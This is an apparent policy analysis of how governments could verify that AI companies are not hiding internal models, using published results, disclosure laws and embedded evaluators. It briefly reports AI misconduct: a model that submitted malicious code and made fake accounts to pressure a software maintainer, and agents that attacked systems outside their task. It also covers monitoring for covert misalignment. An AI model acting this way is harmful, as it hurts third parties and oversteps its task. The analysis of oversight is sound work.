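| Average result in the October release (OpenAI) | "Internal frontier model" | Equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |

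OpenAI's success on Navier–Stokes, the most spectacular result of the autumn, is rather weak evidence of a hidden lead, because an outsider can't tell how much of it was due to the model. OpenAI used a new model but also an enormous amount of computing, with about 4,200 times as many tokens as Anthropic used on the zeta function. It reported no equivalent attempt with GPT-6 Astra. Staff also helped the agents. When some agents solved the Euler problem, staff moved others from the remaining prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also pooled the most useful ideas from different groups of agents.

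The October results are stronger evidence. In *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Dent (2026) reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took an amount of computing that an ordinary subscriber could use in an afternoon. If subscribers couldn't get similar results from the public model with similar effort, the difference must come mostly from the model.

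The published results could partly reflect luck, though. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and published 372 sets of results, or roughly nine per hundred problems. A weak model will solve a few problems if it tries enough of them. With a 1% chance on each of 400 problems, it would solve about four, and the chance of at least one success would be 98%. Someone who saw only those four proofs would greatly overestimate the model. A recipient would like to know how many of the same 4,000 problems a public model could solve on the same budget.

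A recipient could run a version of this experiment itself. Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems in its September effort would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a consistent figure from OpenAI's executives, who told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars". A government could afford to spend that much on the best public model. If the public model produced results as hard as the secret model's, the recipient would have no reason to suspect that the secret model was ahead.

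The recipient would have to choose fresh problems or keep the model off the internet, because the original solutions are now online. Even then, an unsuccessful run would be weak evidence against OpenAI, since its staff may be better at organising thousands of agents. A successful run would be stronger evidence in a provider's favour.

### System cards, risk reports and incident reports

Companies also publish safety documents, which cover more fields than mathematics. System cards are the most informative. The one for Mythos Preview gave the date of first internal use, which a mathematical result could not have revealed. But a company normally publishes a system card when it launches a model, so the recipient can't use the card to discover a model that hasn't launched. After the launch, the recipient can use it to calculate how long the model was kept secret, and perhaps to argue for an earlier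 delivery date.

Risk reports could fill this gap, because a company can discuss unreleased models in them. How well they do so depends on their timing and on what the company leaves out. Anthropic's February 2026 report covered models only up to Opus 4.6, though staff began using Mythos Preview that month. If a company reports every six months, a model that enters service the day after one report can go unreported until the next. Redactions can also mislead readers. METR, an independent evaluation group, thought worse of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples missing from the public version of a later report.

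One advantage of incident reports over the other sources is that the provider doesn't always control them. In July 2026, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published its investigation in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*. Anthropic had already announced Mythos 5 in June, but if the model had been secret, a report like this would have revealed its existence, a date by which it was in use and an example of what it could do.

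A recipient can't rely on accidents of this kind. Most models will never cause one that outsiders notice, and such an accident is less likely when a company keeps its best model on isolated computers for AI research.

### Google DeepMind's index and an outside estimate of research speed

An index of all of a company's models would be much closer to what a recipient needs. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind keeps an internal capability index and reported in October 2026 that it had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing and more investment by the organisation. DeepMind said that AI hadn't significantly accelerated its own progress.

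If such an index included every internal model, with dates, a recipient could read off the gap between the internal and public frontiers instead of guessing *R* from a theorem. A steady trend would also be reassuring, since a hidden model far ahead of the others would appear as a jump. But the company chooses which tests and models the index includes, and the trend stays smooth if it leaves out its best model. A recipient would need the list of models, their individual scores, and some way to confirm that the list was complete.

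The company's explanation of the trend is even harder to check. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This doesn't strictly contradict the October report, because AI could be contributing a great deal while progress stays steady if progress would otherwise have slowed. Still, a recipient that had relied on the October report to judge how quickly it was falling behind would have had reason to ask the company more questions in December.

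The AI Futures Project, an outside forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, estimated in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. This was its main evidence for moving its forecast much earlier. The group now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a good deal.

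Such an estimate is a poor way to detect hidden models, because a lab's research might speed up either because of a secret model or because its staff have learned to make better use of a public one. The group is independent of the lab, so it has no product to promote, but it still relies on what the lab and its employees reveal.

The estimate is more useful for deciding how long a lag to accept. If AI made a provider's internal progress one and a half times as fast, the earlier index would gain one and a half points a month instead of one. (This is a generous assumption, because faster research doesn't necessarily produce proportionately faster progress.) A recipient six months behind the internal frontier would then be nine points behind instead of six. To keep the gap at six points, it would have to negotiate the lag down to four months. It would make sense to do this before signing, since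 the provider will be less willing to shorten the lag once the recipient has given up its own programme.

### How the choice of what to publish distorts the picture

Companies chose to publish nearly all of these signals. Willison noticed that OpenAI published its ten results in August without saying how many attempts had failed. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi, quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown admitting that the company had tried other major problems without success. OpenAI improved on this in October by giving the number of problems attempted. Leaving out failures makes a model look more capable than it is on average, but it doesn't make a correct proof wrong, so the published proofs still establish a minimum for the model's capability.

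A more serious problem for a recipient is that providers choose which models to publish work from. OpenAI described the model behind the August results as its "next major model" and was selling it by September. It said it was working to release the October model as well. A famous theorem is excellent advertising for a coming product. A company has no such reason to publicise a model it means to keep for its own research, so outsiders will probably see less of such models, and these are the ones a recipient has most reason to worry about. Axios reported on 24 November that both OpenAI and Anthropic hold models far more powerful than their public ones, but that information came from insiders rather than published work.

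Rivalry also affects when companies publish. OpenAI began its September effort because of rumours that someone else had solved two of the prize problems, and it published three days after finding its solution. Without the rumours, the public might have learned of the new model weeks later. A recipient benefits from this kind of competition, but would no longer do so if the leading companies merged, agreed to keep quiet, or one pulled so far ahead that it stopped caring about being first.

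A lag guarantee would change what companies publish. At present, a provider that reveals a powerful internal model gains prestige, customers and perhaps a higher share price. Under a guarantee, it would also give the recipient evidence for a claim against it. It could avoid this by publishing later, crediting "Claude" or "our models" without a version, or publishing nothing.

If the guarantee makes a provider more cautious about publishing, its silence becomes much weaker evidence that it has no hidden model. Suppose a recipient thinks there is a 50% chance that a provider has a hidden model well ahead of its public ones. Suppose also that a provider with such a model would publish something from it within a year 80% of the time. After a year with no publication, the recipient can lower its estimate to about 17%. If caution has cut the chance of publication to 10%, a year of silence lowers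 the estimate only to about 47%.

The contract could make this worse if it started the lag period on the day a provider publishes a result, since the provider would then gain by delaying publication. A better contract would start the period at first internal use and require the provider, within a few days of publishing any result, to state which model produced it and when staff began using that model. The provider might still lie, but its false statement would be specific enough for a later leak, system card or employee to expose.

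## What disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union reveal

A company can choose whether to publish a theorem, but the law requires some reports on its internal models. California already requires large AI companies to report on the risks of models they use internally. New York will do so from 1 January 2027, and the European Union's rules cover some of the same models. None of these laws requires a company to say when its staff first used a model. The most relevant reports also go confidentially to a regulator, so a foreign state would not see them.

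The laws still matter to a recipient because adding a few lines to a report companies must already write is easier than creating a new kind of inspection. The table lists the duties relevant to internal models. The thresholds are given in operations, the individual calculations computers perform to train a model.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
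|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations, and company revenue over $500 million a year | The same, if the model has some connection to New York | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Trigger | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | For notification, crossing the threshold or knowing that a model will; for a model report, placing the model on the market |
| Content | A summary of the assessment | The same | For notification, evidence about the threshold; for a model report, capabilities, test results and uses |
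| Frequency | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months, or another schedule that the regulator accepts | Notification within two weeks; model report at release, with later updates |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office of the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt, but the office may share it with other governmental entities | Confidential, with some sharing between regulators |
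| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

### California's quarterly summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

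The duty therefore covers risk assessments, and a company doesn't separately have to list its models. If it has an internal model that is very good at designing drugs and that it considers harmless, it could probably comply without naming that model, or by discussing "our internal systems" as a group. A recipient of the promised access would want that model just as much as a dangerous one.

Companies can also choose a "reasonable" schedule other than every three months, as long as they tell the office in writing.

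Companies file the summaries through a confidential portal, which Cal OES describes on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Only officials with a specific need to know may read them, and the public can't request them. SB 53 lets the office send the federal government reports of serious incidents and reports from employees, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the quarterly summaries. If the federal government made the promise, it might not be able to use California's files to check what American companies had.

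Two other provisions of SB 53 could help the federal government keep a model secret. The law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. If a federal agency commissioned a model under a contract that required secrecy, the developer might not have to file anything.

SB 53 requires a company to publish a separate report when it "deploys" a model, meaning that it gives the model to a third party to use. The law was in force when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected organisations, so the company presumably had to publish such a report by that day. The report must include the release date, intended uses and summaries of risk assessments, among other things. The law does not require the date of first internal use, 24 February, which Anthropic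 chose to add.

Giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A company could therefore delay the public report while pilot customers use the model, by arguing that they are evaluating it.

### What New York adds

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and negotiated amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law, with the same thresholds and quarterly summaries. It covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so a company could try to avoid the law by keeping a secret model out of the state.

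New York's regulator has more power than California's over the reports. A company that wants a different schedule needs the regulator's agreement. The regulator may also, at its discretion, pass the summaries to "other governmental entities", which the Act doesn't define. The legislature probably meant American agencies, but nothing in the definitions rules out a foreign government.

The office can also write rules, and the Act lets it consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. Without a new law, it could perhaps use this power to require the date of a model's first internal use. Officials would need a safety reason, but they could easily argue that they need the date to know how long the public has been exposed to a risk.

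The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also requires each large developer to register by filing a statement of its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and to renew it at least every two years. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed. A recipient could use the list to find out which companies to ask about secret models, but the statements don't list any models.

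New York is still setting up enforcement. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the new office's first full-time hire in September. Registration opened on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Because the office is so new, it will probably accept most of the companies' summaries without checking them at first.

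### When the European duties begin

Some EU duties begin before a company places a model on the market, but the most detailed report does not fall due until then.

The earliest duty is notification. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so a notification could fall due before training ends. This would warn a recipient earlier than either American law does. But the notification only has to show that the model meets the threshold, not how capable the model turned out to be or when staff began using it.

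It is less certain that the duty applies to a model the company never sells. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that the Act's scope clause mentions general-purpose models only in connection with "placing on the market". But under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting into service includes a company's "own use". Companies normally connect an internal model to tools and other software before relying on it, so on this reading the Act would cover most such models.

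The same recital excuses some models used for purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Another exemption covers systems built solely for scientific research, but the paper argues that this exemption shouldn't cover a company using AI to develop its next product. These readings are plausible but untested. They also concern use inside the EU, so a company whose staff use a model only in San Francisco would have a better argument that the Act doesn't apply, at least until it offers that model to Europeans.

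Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. They also submit a framework describing their general approach to safety, which is most of what the regulator gets for a model used only internally.

The model report is much more useful, because it contains test results and descriptions of what the model can do. Measure 7.1 of the Code also requires it to describe "how the model has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing other models. An accurate report on a model that had been used for six months to help build its successor would mention that work. The company wouldn't have to give the dates, though, and the regulator would receive the report only when the company placed the model on the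 market.

### Gaps that remain

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* examined these laws in January 2026, along with a proposed federal law, and found three weaknesses. The first is unclear scope. California and New York require companies to describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. The missing definition affects the published safety framework more than the quarterly summaries, which cover "internal use" without that qualification.

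The second weakness is that regulators assess models at fixed points while companies keep changing them. In the paper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the company judges each change too small to matter, it discloses nothing new until the quarterly summary.

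Third, regulators depend on the companies for their information. They receive summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them. They may have the power to demand more, but they must first know what to ask for. Under the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, for example, the Department of Energy could request a model's code, training data and weights, but a company could run a powerful internal model for years without the department learning that it existed. Even with a well-written declaration, the recipient would have trouble knowing whether it was complete.

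Three states have acted since January. New York settled its text in March without adding a date of first use. Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law that takes effect in 2027, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California announced further steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

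The most relevant proposed change is SB 27, a bill introduced in California on 7 December that would make companies wait before using new models for AI research and development (Mowshowitz 2026, *RTFB*). To enforce the wait, a regulator would have to know when a model was ready and when staff began using it for research. If the bill passes, companies may therefore have to record the dates needed for a lag guarantee.

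### What the reporting proposals would add

The laws leave companies a good deal of freedom over what to put in their reports, and two publications from 2026 try to be more specific. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* lists 15 example disclosures in four categories. The table's last column rates their value to a recipient, which the paper was not written to assess.

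| Category | What companies would disclose | Value for checking a lag guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones; scores on tests of AI research and coding; share of internal computing that runs them; fields where they differ from public models | High: shows that a better model exists and roughly how much better it is |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Moderate: shows what the provider gains while the recipient waits |
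| Safety mitigations | Safeguards; how the company has stress-tested them; scores on tests for misaligned behaviour | Low |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules for staff; behaviours the company watches for; how often it reviews its practices; who has access | Mostly low, but the number of staff with access would show whether a "small testing group" is really small |

The paper cites Anthropic's disclosure that staff using Mythos Preview reported becoming four times as productive on average. Even if the true gain was much smaller, a few months of exclusive use could be worth a lot to a provider.

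The paper recommends starting with four of the disclosures, because they offer a large benefit at little cost or risk to companies. Only one, a broad account of how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, would help a recipient much. The other three cover safeguards, monitoring for bad behaviour, and human review.

The paper also considered asking how many internal deployments were active at once and how long each had been running, but gave these questions lower priority. That is reasonable for safety, since a regulator worried about an accident next week should care more about safeguards than about when the model was deployed. The priorities are nearly reversed for a lag guarantee, because the recipient needs the number to help check that the list of models is complete, and the duration to work out when access to each is due.

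The paper's definition of an internal model would also need widening, because it covers only models used for "privileged tasks" such as AI research. It would exclude a secret model that the provider used only to trade shares or design drugs, even though the provider would be getting the sort of benefit that the recipient is waiting for.

The second publication, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's guide, comes closer to providing the timing information a recipient needs. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single standard report that a company could use in California, New York and the EU. They want a company to write one whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, so the report would mark roughly when the promised lag should begin.

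They also suggest that companies can generally limit the report to their most capable or highest-risk internal model. This would keep the report short, and a recipient mostly wants the best model. But the company would decide which model is best, and there may be no single model that is best at everything. It could report its strongest hacking model and leave out a model that is better at science.

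### How long a quarterly report can leave a model hidden

Suppose a company files a summary on 31 March and its staff start using a new model on 1 April. Even if the next summary describes the model fully, the regulator won't hear of it until the end of June, about 90 days later. The average wait would be about 45 days if companies introduced models at random times, but a company that wanted to gain time would introduce a model the day after filing.

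If the lag starts at the report, this wait adds to it. The table shows the worst case for several reporting rules, assuming the recipient sees each report on the day of filing.

| When the company must report | Longest hidden period | True lag if it promised 180 days | True lag if it promised 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 7 days of first use | 7 days | 187 days | 37 days |
| Every 90 days | 90 days | 270 days | 120 days |
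| Every 180 days | 180 days | 360 days | 210 days |
| Once a year | 365 days | 545 days | 395 days |

The parties can remove most of this delay by counting the lag from the model's first use and including that date in the report. With a 180-day guarantee and quarterly reports, the recipient has less notice but still learns of the model by day 90 and can claim it on day 180.

This works only if the report arrives before the model is due. Let *T* be the number of days between reports, *s* the time it takes a report to reach the recipient, and *L* the promised lag. The recipient can always claim on time if:

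*T* + *s* ≤ *L*

If a provider reports quarterly and a regulator has 30 days to review and forward each report, the lag must be at least 120 days for the recipient to know about a model by the time access is due. Under a 30-day guarantee, the recipient could learn on day 120 that it should have had the model on day 30. Anyone negotiating a short lag therefore needs the provider to report each model when it first uses it.

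Anthropic's staff, for example, began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. If Anthropic reported to California at the end of each calendar quarter, its next summary would have been due 35 days later, on 31 March. That was five days after the press reported the leak and a week before the announcement, so the regulator would have had little advantage over anyone who had read the press reports. If the quarterly schedule had instead put a filing on 23 February, the next summary would have come in late May.

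Periodic reports can also miss a model altogether. A company could start using one in April, replace it in June and then describe only the models in use on 30 June. A declaration should cover every model used during the period, including those already retired.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends reporting after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The weakness is that the company would have to judge which changes are significant. The paper also acknowledges that frequent triggers might encourage rushed or improper reports. A lag guarantee can use a simpler trigger, which is when an internal model scores higher than the best public model on any test in an agreed set.

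### A specimen declaration

A declaration for a lag guarantee could fit on one page. The company, models and scores in this example are invented.

*Declaration by Company A for 1 July to 30 September 2027*

1. During this period the company used two models, K7 and K8, that score higher than its best public model on at least one agreed test.
2. Anyone at the company, including a small group or an AI agent, first used K7 for work other than training or testing it on 14 May 2027. The equivalent date for K8 is 1 September 2027.
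3. Pretraining ended on 20 March for K7 and on 11 July for K8.
4. On the agreed index, K7 scores 106 and K8 scores 111. The best public model scores 100. The company ran these tests between 20 and 24 September.
5. Further training on 9 August raised K7's score from 103 to 106.
6. The company uses both models for coding and AI research. Four outside customers have used K7 since 1 August. None has used K8.
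7. The company used no other model during this period that beats its best public model on any agreed test. It has checked this against its records of computing use and staff access.
8. The company will report any new model of this kind within seven days of first use, and any error in this declaration within seven days of finding it.

*Signed by the chief executive*

Under a 180-day guarantee counted from first use, K7 is due on 10 November 2027 and K8 on 28 February 2028. The recipient can work out both dates from the second item. Neither American law nor the EU's model report requires that item.

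That item also counts use by a small testing group. A company could still describe ordinary coding as a test of the model, so the parties might add a limit, such as a maximum number of users or hours.

The fifth item lets the recipient distinguish the May version of K7 from the better August one. The contract would still have to specify whether the August improvement comes with the model or has its own 180-day lag.

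The seventh item is the hardest to check and probably the most important. If the company left out a third model, it could later say it had misunderstood the form, but that excuse would be much harder to make if it had signed an explicit denial.

### The companies' objections

The most obvious objection to disclosure is that it could reveal trade secrets. Competitors who learned that a company had finished a large training run, or had moved much of its computing to internal research, could infer its strategy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that companies can publish general summaries and give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders, under confidentiality agreements. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals have comparable arrangements, but acknowledges that it takes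 effort to set up secure facilities and find qualified staff.

This reply is less reassuring when the reader is a foreign government, which may have companies of its own to favour and computers that are easier to break into. But a recipient needs far less information than a safety regulator does. The specimen declaration contains nothing about safeguards, training methods or the amount of computing used. A competitor who saw it would mainly learn how quickly the company is progressing, which is sensitive but much less so than how the company is making that progress.

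Disclosure might also make companies race. If one reports that it has moved a large share of its computing to internal AI research, its rivals may feel they have to do the same. The paper again proposes keeping such figures out of public reports. The recipient has promised not to develop frontier AI, so the figures would not draw it into the race, but a leak from its ministry would alarm the developers still competing.

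Disclosure can also burden companies, partly because some tests of AI research ability are expensive and hard to run reliably. The paper suggests running them only for major updates or every 90 days, and notes that companies already publish such scores when they release models. It predicts that most of the cost will come at the start, when a company has to compile an inventory of its internal models, but doesn't estimate the amount. A company that can't compile this inventory couldn't reliably keep a lag guarantee.

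The accuracy of these reports is a greater worry than their cost. The paper says outsiders can't easily verify a report, but argues that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record could embarrass them later. That may be true of safety reports, but under a lag guarantee a company that reports a model must provide access to it within months, so it has a much stronger incentive to leave the model out.

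### What a foreign state would learn

A foreign state would learn only what California's law makes public. It could read each company's safety framework and, once a company deployed a model, the transparency report with its release date. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will also publish annual reports on serious incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. None of these documents has to disclose an unreleased model.

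It would also get the list of registered companies from New York. It could ask the office to share the quarterly summaries with it as a "governmental entity", but the office would not have to agree, and the federal government might well object. American states may start sharing such reports among themselves first. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as the secure channel.

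A recipient inside the EU would be better placed, because the Commission could receive a notification during training and a detailed report at release. But these documents would go to the Commission, not to national governments, and officials who received them for safety supervision might not be free to use them in a dispute over access. Article 78 of the AI Act also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a suitable confidentiality arrangement. This is the clearest legal route in any of the three systems for sharing such information with a foreign government, but it is useful only if the Commission knows about the model.

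The confidentiality rules in California and New York restrict what regulators may do with the summaries, but neither law appears to stop a company from giving its own summary to someone else. It may therefore be simpler for a lag guarantee to require the company to send the recipient a copy of every filing, with the specimen declaration attached, unless export controls or other security rules forbid it. The company would then have to mislead its regulator to give the recipient a false summary.

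The American fines would add little to that deterrent. If a court counted each false quarterly summary as one violation, hiding a model for a year would cost at most $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. In the EU, a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, but only if the Act covered the hidden model. A company that left a harmless but very capable model out of its summaries might not break the American laws at all. The guarantee would need its own penalty for a false declaration, large enough to outweigh what a company could gain from a few more months of exclusive access to its best model.

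## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A false declaration is much riskier for a company if an outsider can compare it with the company's records. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic began letting evaluators from another organisation work in its offices, and OpenAI agreed to do the same. Both companies wanted outsiders to check their safety work. An evaluator with enough access could also tell a recipient when a secret model went into use and whether the recipient had received an equivalent model, without revealing anything else about the secret one.

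### Amodei's case for embedded evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the arrangement in September as part of a plan to slow AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task.

A promise to slow down is about as hard to check as a lag guarantee, because both depend on what companies do with models that outsiders can't see. Amodei wants every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this and asked governments to require it of other companies. In November,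 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation, alongside limits on the speed of development.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise long before then, during internal use. An evaluator who arrives a week before release also has to take the company's word for when internal use began, which is the date a recipient needs to check the promised lag.

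### The terms at each company

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

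OpenAI has agreed a separate scope of work with each of four organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies their inner workings). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

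| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, and staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests and records |
| What the company can remove from reports | Narrow categories of information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
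| Results on internal-only models | Publishable, subject to redaction | Publishable, subject to redaction | Not publishable |

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment it published in November, but it got free use of Anthropic's models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the new agreements but argues they fall well short of that pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

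The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious problem for a recipient. Transluce's staff could spend six weeks testing a model far ahead of anything on sale, but their public report would cover only released models. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a few people outside the company's management will read them.

Apollo's restriction is that it can't publish what employees tell its staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that a secret model had been in use since March, Apollo would need to find a record of it or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing this. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

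### What METR learned from confidential material

METR's review of 20 October illustrates how much an outsider can learn from a single confidential document. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody had intended. They did not yet have employee-like access and worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report.

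Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to its safeguards and its efforts to train models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign ministry that had read the public version carefully would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way of knowing it.

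The reviewers were uncertain about what models might do in situations nobody had tested. The date a model was first used is much easier to establish, because it is a past event and its use leaves access logs, computing bills and messages between colleagues. An evaluator who can't rule out misalignment might still be able to establish that date to within a day.

Anthropic also described how much AI was speeding up its research differently in the two versions. In the public one, it said that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it put its central estimate just below two and called that more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public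 sentence was defensible, but a recipient that relied on it would not have known how close to two the company thought it was.

METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, investigating the speed-up with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

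If progress is twice as fast as before, a 180-day lag leaves a recipient as far behind as a 360-day lag would have earlier. With METR's low and high figures, the equivalent lag is 234 or 540 days.

The public saw little of the evidence for this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

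For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing. The November assessment drew on far more confidential data, and most of the best evidence was missing from the published version. The November terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, which would include the date its staff first used a secret model. A recipient therefore shouldn't assume that an evaluator with a right to publish can publish the necessary evidence.

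On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions and asked to see the missing evidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A recipient of promised access therefore needs to secure its own right to information before it signs, since even a committee of a friendly parliament couldn't get this evidence by asking for it afterwards.

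METR has criticised Anthropic in print. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that checks individual survey answers could probably also check a date in a declaration.

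### The White House Accord

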